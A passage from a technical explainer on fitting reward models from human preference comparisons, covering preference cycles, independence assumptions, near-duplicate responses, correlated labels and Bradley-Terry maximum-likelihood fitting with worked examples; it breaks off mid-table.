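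Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reach almost the opposite conclusion from a different test. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. The models judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt. For each triple of items, the researchers measured how far the choice probabilities fell short of strong transitivity, and compared this with the shortfall in simulations of a single ranking plus noise. The measured shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases, and it persisted when they held the wording and order fixed.

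For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Many of the other violations may not be cycles, because strong transitivity can fail even when the preferences still form a consistent order. The simulation also approximates each item's unknown score with its Borda count, which is its average win rate against all the others, so the test doesn't quite rule out every model with a single ranking.

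Chawla and colleagues explain the violations as Condorcet's paradox inside a single model. In their account, a language model has several consistent orderings. For each choice, it draws one ordering at random, then either follows that ordering's Bradley-Terry scores or, some of the time, picks an option at random. They fitted mixtures of up to five orderings and tested them on held-out pairs. The mixture matched or beat a single set of scores in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

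A mixture of orderings is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the violations. Gemma 4 31B significantly violated strong transitivity on the moral dilemmas, yet its fitted mixture had only one ordering there, so something else must cause those violations. Correlated noise could also look like extra orderings, as the paper acknowledges. Nor do the orderings have to represent values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which is confusion about the city's size.

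Chawla and colleagues also applied the mixture to human choices in the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. An ordering that protects children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of comparisons, one that protects law-abiding, high-status people for 26%, and a third for 15%. Such different priorities could produce a Condorcet cycle, but these proportions make one unlikely. If 59% of people followed the same ranking without error, every majority vote between two options would match that ranking.

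### Why preference datasets rarely contain a cycle

Only closed loops of comparisons can reveal a cycle, and most training data contains few of them. Where annotators did compare all three pairs in a triple, each pair usually has a single label, so a cycle could easily be noise. Clearly distinguishing a two-thirds majority from an even split takes about 40 votes per pair, or about 120 for a triple like Condorcet's.

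Other datasets contain many closed triples, but their format rules out cycles. An InstructGPT ranking of nine responses contains 84 closed triples, none of which can be cyclic because a ranking is an order. Someone who would have given cyclic answers to separate questions had to break the cycle to complete the ranking. Cycles could still appear between annotators, but only if several people ranked the same responses. Numerical ratings rule out cycles in the same way.

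This can affect even very large collections, including the dataset from Jahan and colleagues. At least 95% of its comparisons come from a source that infers preferences from votes on sites such as Reddit. A comment counts as preferred if it appeared later than another comment but has a higher vote score. Vote scores are numbers, so preferences derived from them can't form a cycle, whatever the readers thought. The absence of cycles in such datasets is therefore weak evidence that people's preferences are transitive.

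### Models that allow cycles

A network that reads both responses together can represent any pattern of preferences, including cycles. But comparing 100 responses with one another this way takes 4,950 evaluations, compared with 100 for a reward model, and the result can change with the order of the two responses. The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoids both problems. It reads each response once and represents it with several numbers instead of one. In the simplest version each response has two numbers, a and b, and

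$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(a_1 b_2 - b_1 a_2)$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the expression in parentheses, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. If b is 1 for every response, the expression becomes a₁ − a₂ and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. The model can also represent a cycle, in which each of three responses beats the next, if their a and b values are the coordinates of points evenly spaced around a circle centered at the origin. With a radius of about 0.89, each beats the next two-thirds of the time, as in Condorcet's example. Larger versions give each response several pairs of coordinates and add up the resulting expressions. With enough pairs, the model can reproduce any set of choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

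Zhang and colleagues report that their model consistently beats a Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. On a test set of cyclic preferences, their model is almost perfectly accurate, while the Bradley-Terry model does no better than guessing. But they constructed those cycles from the ratings in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, so although the result shows that their model can learn cycles, it isn't evidence that annotators produce them.

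Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a weakness in this design. With two numbers per response, no response can beat every member of a cycle, because a response only beats those within the half circle ahead of it and a cycle extends further around than that. More numbers help, but for any fixed quantity of them some cycles remain for which it is impossible. A correct answer should be able to beat three flawed ones even if annotators disagree about the flawed ones. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score to the cyclic part:

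$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\underbrace{r_1 - r_2}_{\text{transitive}} + \underbrace{v_1^{\top} W v_2}_{\text{cyclic}}\big)$$

Here v₁ and v₂ are the lists of numbers for the two responses, and W is a table of weights that makes the second term skew-symmetric. The network still reads each response only once. This hybrid improved on the earlier models on RewardBench 2, with a gain of 1.23% for a 2-billion-parameter model in the paper's highlighted example. The benchmark marks certain answers as correct, so its labels contain no cycles. The gain probably comes from the model's extra flexibility or from how it trains, and is little evidence that cycles matter in practice.

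Policy training also has to change, because a cycle leaves no highest score to aim for. Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward with a game between two policies. The goal is a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy. In Condorcet's example, that policy produces A, B and C equally often. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses voting theory to argue that a model should give the response that beats every other in a majority vote, if one exists, and otherwise choose probabilistically.

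Nash learning is more complicated than maximizing a score, because each response must be compared with another, and its practical advantage is uncertain. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) compared three small policies on 500 prompts, using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. The policy trained with Nash learning won only about 45% of the time against each of the others. One of the others was trained only to avoid responses on which a group of preference models disagreed, with no reward for winning comparisons. The experiment was small and didn't include a policy trained on Bradley-Terry scores.

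Formenti and colleagues also calculate how the extra flexibility affects the guaranteed limit on error when the amount of data is fixed. They consider a case where true scores exist and annotators label every pair equally often. One method estimates each choice probability separately from its own labels, while another estimates a score for each response from all its comparisons. The limit on the largest error is higher for separate estimation, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of responses. At 95% confidence, their formulas give a factor of about 1.8 for nine responses and about 6 for 100. A General Preference Model shares information between responses, so the increase should be smaller, but it still requires estimating more from the same labels.

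Developers who keep the Bradley-Terry model can reply that cycles are too rare to justify these drawbacks. The Arena results support them, since the cyclic part of the votes is small and correcting for similar models hardly changes the ranking. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* also recommends fitting Bradley-Terry scores, after comparing every model with every other. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) accepts that human preferences are often intransitive but uses Bradley-Terry as a smooth approximation. Its curation process finds groups of training labels that form cycles, then corrects or down-weights those that contradict a trusted reward model. The full process, which combines people and AI, reached 84% agreement with human judgments on subjective questions, compared with 76% for human annotation alone.

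The reply is convincing for questions on which most people agree, but weaker for contested ones, where a cycle may reflect real disagreement that the Skywork procedure would treat as a mistake. A model that allows cycles solves only part of that problem. It would reproduce all three majorities if fitted to the votes of Condorcet's three annotators, but it would not show that each annotator had a consistent ranking.

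## Three independence assumptions

Reward modeling also relies on three different assumptions that researchers call independence. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the odds between two responses don't depend on which other responses are available. Statistical independence of the records means that each comparison in the dataset is drawn unaffected by the others. Winner-loser independence means that, for a given prompt, the winning response gives no information about which response lost.

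### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. Drivers have no reason to switch, so we would expect 50% of commuters to drive and 25% to take each bus. But independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay at 1 to 1. The odds between the two buses are also 1 to 1, so each option must get one third, and a third of the drivers would have to switch to a bus.

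In symbols, the assumption is that for any two sets of options S and T that both contain y₁ and y₂,

$$\frac{P(y_1 \mid S)}{P(y_2 \mid S)} = \frac{P(y_1 \mid T)}{P(y_2 \mid T)}$$

Luce's extension of the Bradley-Terry model to larger sets has this property. It makes each option's probability proportional to e^r, so the ratio between two options' probabilities is e raised to their margin, whatever else is on offer. The property comes from the independent noise in the latent-score account. In reality, a commuter who likes one bus likes the other, but the model treats impressions of the two buses as varying independently. Adding the second bus therefore raises the chance that a bus makes the best impression, and together the two attract as many people as one bus with a score higher by ln 2, or about 0.69.

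Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, give a similar example with "dog", "cat" and "feline" as three guesses at someone's favorite pet. They argue that preferences between texts violate the assumption because almost any text has near-equivalents.

Their example also shows why pairwise data can't confirm the assumption. Suppose half of people prefer dogs, half prefer cats, and everyone picks at random between the two words for cat. All three pairs then split 50–50, and equal Bradley-Terry scores fit them perfectly. The model fails only when people choose among all three words, where it predicts a one-third share for "dog" and the true share is one half. Pairwise data can refute the assumption indirectly, because the assumption implies that odds multiply across pairs. But data that pass this test don't determine what people would choose from a larger set.

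Xu and colleagues consider the flaw minor when the standard recipe is used with pairwise comparisons. It becomes serious when annotators pick the best of three or more responses. Suppose 60% of people prefer concise answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, and each set contains two concise answers and one detailed answer. The concise answers split their supporters and get 30% each, while the detailed one gets 40%. The fitted model therefore scores the detailed answer higher than either concise one by ln(4/3), which is about 0.29, although most people prefer concise answers. A model fitted to comparisons between one concise and one detailed answer would instead score the concise one higher by 0.41.

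Xu and colleagues prove a general version for a population with two kinds of taste. The fit favors the unpopular kind of response if the share of people who prefer the popular kind is smaller than that kind's average share of the responses in mixed sets, which contain both kinds. In mixed pairs, each kind is always half of the responses, so the fit favors the kind most people prefer. But if a language model writes the popular kind 80% of the time, that kind makes up about 66% of the responses in mixed sets of four. If only 60% of people prefer it, training on these sets leads to a policy that writes almost nothing but the unpopular kind. The result also applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

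They tested this with a small PaLM 2 reward model and a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. Another GPT-4 prompt simulated the annotators, who chose an informative answer about 70% of the time. After training on pairs, the reward model predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. After training on sets with one short answer and three informative ones, its accuracy fell below 50%. In those sets, the 70% was split among three informative answers, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the short one. The experiment is artificial, but it shows that changing the annotation format can reverse what a reward model learns.

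Xu and colleagues suggest that converting such choices into pairs might help, though they warn of other possible flaws. The conversion can still favor the short answer if we record the chosen answer as beating each of the other three. Each time the short answer is chosen, it gains three wins over informative answers, but each time an informative answer is chosen, it gains only one win over the short answer. If annotators choose the short answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time, the short answer still wins 56% of the pairs between short and informative answers. A full ranking avoids this, because annotators who prefer informative answers would place all three above the short one.

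The assumption also matters when developers use the scores to train a policy, which chooses among all the responses it could write. The standard objective partly limits the problem because it only rescales the starting model's probabilities. If ten paraphrases of an answer have equal scores, they share the probability that the starting model gave to that answer, and their total doesn't grow just because there are ten of them.

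Methods that use the policy's own probabilities as scores lack this protection. One is inclusive learning, which is meant to match the variety of people's preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea, which has 10 possible wordings, and 40% prefer another. To match the pairwise votes, the policy must make each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. The popular idea then gets 60% of the policy's output if the other idea also has 10 wordings, 13% if it has 100, and 1.5% if it has 1,000. Longer answers usually have more possible wordings, so Xu and colleagues expect this method to favor longer answers. They prove that a related published method, sequence likelihood calibration, fails in the same way.

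### Near-duplicates in the comparison pool

Near-duplicates can also distort an ordinary pairwise fit. Voting theorists use "clone" for a candidate who is almost identical to another, and they prefer voting rules whose winner doesn't change when a clone enters the race. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapts this criterion to reward models. It requires that adding a response very similar to an existing one barely change any score, provided that the data reflect the true choice probabilities.

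They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit, with a penalty on large scores, doesn't meet this requirement. When every pair gets equal weight, the fit ranks responses by their Borda counts, so adding a copy of one response makes results against that response count twice. In their example, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time.

| Response | Average win rate against the others | After adding a copy of C |
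|---|---|---|
| A | 54.5% | 51.3% |
| B | 50.0% | 54.7% |
| C | 45.5% | 47.0% |

The copy moves B into first place, though nobody's opinion has changed, because B does well against C and A does not. These preferences form a cycle, but clones can also reverse a ranking without a cycle. If A beats B 90% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 80% of the time, A starts in first place, but B overtakes it once the pool contains five copies of C.

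Clones cause this problem only if the model is misspecified. If one set of scores reproduced every choice probability, an unpenalized fit with enough data would recover those scores with or without the clones. If no set of scores does, the fitted scores are a compromise, and the mix of responses in the pool determines which comparisons get the most weight.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains why language models are likely to produce such pools. A model tends to give a few typical answers to a prompt, so a sample of its responses contains many paraphrases of the same answer. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

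Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others in the pool. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool, and the fit weights each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights. Adding a near-copy of a response therefore splits the original's weight between the two and leaves their total roughly unchanged. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted fit is robust to near-duplicates if annotators' opinions change smoothly across the space.

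In a demonstration, GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave descriptions of romance the highest average score, but after the researchers added near-duplicates, it scored descriptions of art highest. The weighted fit gave roughly the same averages both times. Procaccia and colleagues note that the demonstration doesn't show how common the problem is, and that real descriptions of Paris might not fall into such distinct groups.

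The weighted method also depends on how developers measure similarity. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers no longer have to find duplicates but must instead define when two responses are close. A measure based on wording might treat "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" as near-copies, although one could be safe and the other dangerous.

A reward model's representation of the text doesn't solve this. That representation determines which responses the model can score differently, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. But even if two paraphrases get the same score, every comparison involving either one still enters the fit, so the answer they share keeps its extra weight.

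### Thirty-six comparisons from one ranking

The fit treats the probability of the whole dataset as the product of the probabilities of the individual choices:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$$

where y⁺ᵢ is the preferred response in record i and y⁻ᵢ the rejected one. Multiplying is correct only if, once the scores are known, the result of one comparison gives no further information about the others.

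Rankings violate this assumption. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A must be above C, but the formula treats A against C as a third choice that could have gone either way. Nine responses form 36 pairs. Separate choices on those pairs could turn out in about 69 billion ways, but there are only 362,880 possible rankings.

We can calculate how much this matters for nine equally good responses that annotators rank at random. If the 36 pairs were compared separately, each response would have an even chance of winning each of its eight comparisons, and its number of wins would have a variance of 2. In a random ranking, its number of wins is equally likely to be anything from zero to eight, so the variance is 6.7. The ranking therefore contains about as much information about the scores as 11 separate comparisons, and error bars that assume 36 would be too narrow by a factor of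 about 1.8.

Ouyang and colleagues encountered this problem when training InstructGPT's reward model. Comparisons from the same ranking were strongly correlated, and when all the pairs were shuffled into one dataset, the model overfitted after a single pass, learning peculiarities of the training data that didn't carry over to new comparisons. They attribute this to the repeated use of each response. A response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass over the shuffled pairs can use it for eight separate updates of the network, which is similar to going through the data several times.

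They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step. The network then needs only one pass for each of the nine responses, instead of 36 passes for the 36 pairs. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably, and training required much less computation. The training objective also divides by the number of pairs, so a ranking of nine, which yields six times as many pairs as a ranking of four, doesn't count six times as much.

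This prevents the repeated updates but doesn't make the comparisons independent. Anyone who calculates error bars from the number of pairs will still overstate how much information the data contain. The equal weighting is also a compromise. By the same calculation as above, a random ranking of four contains about as much information as 3.6 separate comparisons, so a ranking of nine should get about three times the weight of a ranking of four.

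### Repeated annotators and shared prompts

Comparisons can be correlated even if annotators judge one pair at a time. An annotator who dislikes bullet points will reject them in hundreds of records. If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors divided the 33,000 prompts evenly, each judged about 800.

Survey statisticians describe the effect with an effective sample size, the number of independent records that would give equally precise estimates. If n records come from annotators who each supplied m of them, and two labels from the same annotator have correlation ρ, then

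$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose we want to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers, and 40 annotators each judge 800 pairs, giving 32,000 records. If ρ is only 0.01, the effective sample size is about 3,600, and the error bars should be three times as wide as the usual formula gives. If ρ is 0.05, the effective sample size is about 780. Collecting more labels from the same people helps less and less. With ρ at 0.01, even millions of labels from these 40 annotators would provide no more information than 4,000 independent ones, because the remaining uncertainty is about how typical the 40 people are.

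The correction applies to conclusions about people in general. But if developers only want to predict how these 40 contractors would judge new pairs, the contractors' shared tastes are part of what the reward model should learn.

Comparisons that share a prompt are also correlated. If a prompt is ambiguous, an annotator's reading of it affects every pair in that annotator's ranking, and several annotators may misread it in the same way. Shared prompts can also make a test misleading, because a reward model may do well on held-out pairs when the same prompt, or even the same responses, appeared in its training data.

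Ouyang and colleagues took some precautions against this. They removed prompts that shared a long opening with another, used at most 200 prompts from any one customer, and assigned each customer's prompts entirely to training, validation or testing. They also recruited annotators who had produced none of the training data, to check whether the results held for other people. Analysts can get realistic error bars from such data by repeatedly resampling whole annotators or whole prompts instead of individual pairs.

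Liu and colleagues conclude that statistical guarantees for reward models must allow for both dependence and misspecification. They mention that developers often choose new comparisons based on earlier results, which creates further dependence. They also connect disagreement among annotators to random-effects models, which estimate how much individual annotators differ from the average. But these models, like resampling by annotator, require a record of who supplied each label, which the standard triplet omits.

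### Drawing winners and losers independently

Winner-loser independence concerns the two responses within one record. Pukdee and colleagues, who call it positive–negative conditional independence, define it as

$$P(x, y^{+}, y^{-}) = P(x)\; p_{+}(y^{+} \mid x)\; p_{-}(y^{-} \mid x)$$

We could produce the dataset by picking a prompt, drawing a winner from one distribution, p₊, and drawing a loser from another, p₋, without looking at the winner.

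Their Theorem 4.4 has two parts. If the data satisfy this condition, a Bradley-Terry model can represent the choice probabilities exactly, with the score

$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{p_{+}(y \mid x)}{p_{-}(y \mid x)}$$

A response scores high if it is more common among winners than among losers. The odds of y₁ over y₂ are p₊(y₁)p₋(y₂) divided by p₊(y₂)p₋(y₁). This equals the ratio p₊(y₁)/p₋(y₁) divided by the ratio p₊(y₂)/p₋(y₂), so each response contributes its own factor, as the factorization condition requires.

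The other part is a weaker converse. If a Bradley-Terry model can represent the choice probabilities, then some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same choice probabilities, but it need not be the actual dataset. To construct such a dataset, Pukdee and colleagues choose any distribution of losers that covers all the responses. They then multiply each response's probability under that distribution by e^r and rescale to get the distribution of winners.

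Ordinary annotation data usually violate the condition. Suppose every record compares the same two responses, A and B, and A wins 80% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, with odds of 4 to 1. But the winner and loser are not independent, because whenever A wins, B loses. A makes up 80% of the winners and 20% of the losers, and B the reverse, so the log-ratio formula would give odds of 16 to 1. We get the right odds by drawing winners with the same 80–20 split and losers evenly from A and B. This is one of the artificial datasets in the second part of the theorem.

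Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can satisfy the condition by design if they have a "good" generator, such as a strong language model, write every preferred response and a "bad" one, such as a weaker model, write every rejected response. The two generators must answer each prompt separately, and the developers must keep every pair without changing the labels. If a judge discards pairs in which the weaker model did better, the remaining responses are no longer independent. Nor are the responses independent if the bad one is a damaged copy of the good one.

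The score then measures how much more likely the strong model is to write a response than the weak model is. No person has compared the two texts, and the score reflects quality only to the extent that quality distinguishes the two models. If the strong model uses headings four times as often as the weak one and the two are otherwise identical, a response with headings gains ln 4, or about 1.39, whether or not readers like headings. An error that both models make equally often does not change the score. A response that only the strong model could write has no finite score, since its probability under the weak model is zero. Pukdee and colleagues note that the same ratio appears in noise contrastive estimation, a method that trains a model to tell real data from artificial noise.

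Training a policy on these scores teaches it to imitate the strong model. Suppose the policy starts as the weak model and the drift penalty β is 1. The ideal policy multiplies the weak model's probability for each response by p₊/p₋, which gives the strong model's probability. With β at 0.5, it multiplies by the square of that ratio and overshoots the strong model. A habit that is four times as common in the strong model as in the weak model becomes up to 16 times as common in the policy as in the weak model, even if nobody preferred it.

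## How a reward model is fitted

Developers fit a Bradley-Terry model by searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a few items that each have their own score, such as players in a chess league.

### Fitting scores to a table of results

Suppose annotators compare three responses, with ten comparisons for each pair.

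| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| B | 2 | – | 8 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 2 | – | 6 |

These results contain no cycle, but A beats C less often than it beats B, so the odds don't multiply and no set of scores can reproduce all three percentages. Maximum likelihood finds the best compromise. If w_ij is the number of times annotators chose response i over response j, the logarithm of the likelihood is

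$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

At the maximum, a small change in any one score makes no difference. The derivative with respect to r_i is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_i} = \sum_j w_{ij} \;-\; \sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

where n_ij is the number of times annotators compared the pair. The first sum is the number of comparisons that response i won, and the second is the number that the model expects it to win. Setting the derivative to zero makes them equal, so the best-fitting scores give every response as many expected wins as it actually had.

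For the table above, the fitted scores are 0.576 for A, 0 for B and −0.576 for C, if we set their average to zero. They predict that A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time and A beats C 76% of the time. A's expected wins are then 6.4 + 7.6 = 14, as required. The scores reproduce the win totals but not the results for individual pairs. The model predicts that the vote between A and C was the most lopsided, when it was the closest. Other results with the same three totals would produce the same scores.

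A standard test of the Bradley-Terry model compares the likelihood of the fitted scores with that of the raw percentages. With ten comparisons per pair, a mismatch this large would occur between 5% and 6% of the time even if annotators followed the model exactly, so thirty comparisons are barely enough to cast doubt on it. With 100 comparisons per pair and the same percentages, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for the mismatch.

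The equations usually have no closed-form solution, so statisticians solve them step by step. Zermelo's procedure from 1929 works with strengths, π_i = e^(r_i), and repeatedly applies the update

$$\pi_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)}$$

If all three strengths start at 1, the denominator is 10 for every response, so the first round gives 1.4, 1 and 0.6. Further rounds, with B's strength rescaled to 1, lead to 1.78, 1 and 0.56, whose logarithms are the fitted scores. The procedure is now also known as a minorization-maximization algorithm. Each step replaces the likelihood with a simpler function that equals it at the current strengths and lies below it elsewhere, then maximizes that function, so the likelihood never falls.

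Zermelo's procedure can be slow. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) rearranges the same equations into an update that reaches the same scores, in some cases over a hundred times faster. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) shows that the speed depends on updating the strengths one at a time, using the latest values of the others. Updating them all at once can prevent Newman's version from converging, for instance when the results are far from what a Bradley-Terry model would produce.

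Both procedures need a finite solution to exist. A response that won every comparison has no finite score, because raising its score always makes its record more probable. Han and colleagues state that a unique finite solution exists if and only if every response can be reached from every other through a chain of wins. In the table above, C can reach A directly because it beat A four times. A single ranking of nine responses never meets the condition, since the top response is unbeaten and the bottom one has no wins. A dataset in which each response appears in only one comparison also fails to meet it.

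Newman suggests assuming, before seeing any data, that a response's chance of beating an average opponent, one with a score of 0, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. This prior has the same effect as giving each response one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against that opponent. If two responses have been compared once with each other and never with anything else, the fit then gives the winner a 74% chance of winning again, instead of 100%.

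### From a table to a network

A reward model uses a network to compute each score from the text. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) uses the common design, in which an extra layer called the scalar head turns the language model's internal representation of the last token into the score.

Training minimizes the average of a loss over all the comparisons. For a comparison with margin Δ = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻), where y⁺ is the preferred response, the loss is

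$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

Minimizing this average is the same as maximizing the likelihood. The direction in which training adjusts the network's parameters θ comes from the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\, r(x,y^{+}) - \nabla_\theta\, r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

Each update raises Δ, the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The gradient is scaled by 1 − σ(Δ), the network's predicted probability of the opposite choice, so comparisons that contradict the current scores have the most influence.

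| Margin | Loss | Size of the push, 1 − σ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A network that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.693. Wrong labels matter because, once the network has learned to score similar pairs sensibly, a mislabeled pair has a large negative margin. A mislabeled pair with a margin of −2 has a gradient about seven times as large as a correctly labeled pair with a margin of 2.

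The loss on a single label keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. Suppose again that 73% of annotators would prefer the formatted sleep plan to the one-sentence answer. Averaged over many labels, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1, because any larger margin raises the loss on the 27% of labels that favor the short answer by more than it lowers the loss on the rest. But the dataset contains only one label for this pair, so the best margin for that label is infinite, as it is for an unbeaten player.

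Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, describe this as a gap between two losses. The expected loss weights the two possible outcomes by their choice probabilities, such as 0.73 and 0.27, while the loss used in training weights them by 1 and 0. Collecting more labels for each pair would close the gap, but it would take many. Lin, Lu and colleagues calculate that, for choice probabilities between 30% and 70%, estimating the probability to within ten percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels per pair, depending on the confidence required.

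Margins usually stay finite because the network scores many similar pairs with the same parameters. If annotators preferred the formatted answer in 73% of such pairs, and the network treats the pairs alike, the loss is lowest at a margin near 1. If the network memorizes individual records, however, it can fit each label separately, and the margins can grow without limit.

### How developers keep margins under control

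The simplest precaution is to stop after one epoch, meaning one pass through the data, so that the network sees each label only once. (InstructGPT's reward model overfitted even within a single pass until its developers grouped the pairs from each ranking.)

Developers can also replace the label of 1 with a soft label q, which states how probable the recorded preference is. The loss becomes

$$L = -q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

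and it now has a minimum, at a margin of ln(q/(1−q)). A label of 0.9 aims for a margin of 2.2, and a label of 0.999 aims for 6.9. The value of q can come from the share of votes, from the annotator's stated strength of preference, from the predictions of other reward models, or from a fixed discount on every label, which is called label smoothing.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, found that soft labels can help even when preferences are clear. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and selected the 10% of comparisons with the largest average margins. When they trained a new reward model on only these, with ordinary labels, its training loss quickly fell to nearly zero while its loss on other comparisons rose. They concluded that it was learning superficial patterns. With soft labels, the training loss couldn't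 reach zero, and performance improved significantly.

This scheme can represent a tie as a label of 0.5, which pulls the margin towards zero. Many developers drop ties instead. Wang and Bukharin's team, for instance, excluded the 22% of their comparisons in which the combined preference was zero, because they considered these labels unreliable. Without ties, the network gets no direct evidence that two responses can be equally good.

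If annotators record how strongly they prefer a response, developers can add a margin term m to the loss, making it −log σ(Δ − m). Wang and colleagues set m to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A "much better" pair with a score difference Δ of 2 then has a loss of 1.31 instead of 0.127, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. They also tried multiplying the ordinary loss by m, which has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times. Neither method sets an upper limit on Δ.

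Comparisons don't determine the level of the scores, so without a constraint, scores can end up almost anywhere. On the responses in RewardBench, for example, the scores from the best HelpSteer2 model ranged from −33.50 to 2.654. Developers can center the scores by adding a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which discourages both scores from drifting up or down together and has little effect on the margin.

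Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes using several of these precautions together. Cohere found that its reward models heavily memorized their data and that their performance collapsed during a second epoch, so it trained them in two stages on different data.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | About 4 million, classed as lower quality | About 350,000, high quality |
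| Source of labels | A group of reward models relabeled the data | Strength of human preferences, a group of models, or fixed values |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00004 | 0.000003 |

The fixed values were 0.999 for the most trusted comparisons and 0.5 for trusted ties. If the models' labels for a second-stage comparison contradicted the human annotations, Cohere moved that comparison to the first stage. Cohere trained the network first on the large, noisy dataset and then, in much smaller steps, on the smaller, cleaner one. The report includes no separate tests of each component, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

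Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the same likelihood without a separate reward model. Since the ideal policy under the drift penalty is proportional to π_ref e^(r/β), every policy implies a score for each response, which is β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when we subtract one score from another, so the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

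This is the reward model's loss with the margin computed from the policy's own probabilities. A single label therefore has the same unlimited effect, pushing the policy towards giving the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of β.

### What the fit recovers when the model is misspecified

If the Bradley-Terry model can represent the choice probabilities, minimizing the loss with enough data recovers them for every pair that annotators compared. Pukdee and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5.2 what happens in general. With unlimited data, the average loss splits into two parts:

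$$\mathcal{L}(r) = C + \mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta)\big) \Big]$$

Here p is the true choice probability for a pair, σ(Δ) is the model's prediction, and D_KL is the KL divergence between them. The constant C is the loss that remains even for perfect predictions, because annotators' choices vary. The average weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest, in this average, to the true choice probabilities. For a network, it is the closest model that the network can represent.

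If we treat the percentages in the 8-8-6 table as the true choice probabilities, C is 0.558 and the fitted scores have a loss of 0.619. The loss is 0.061 above C because one score per response cannot reproduce all of these percentages. Equal scores for all three responses would give a loss of 0.693.

The weighting has large effects. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, and we change only how often they compare A with C.

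| Comparisons of A with C, for every ten of each other pair | Predicted A over B | Predicted B over C | Predicted A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
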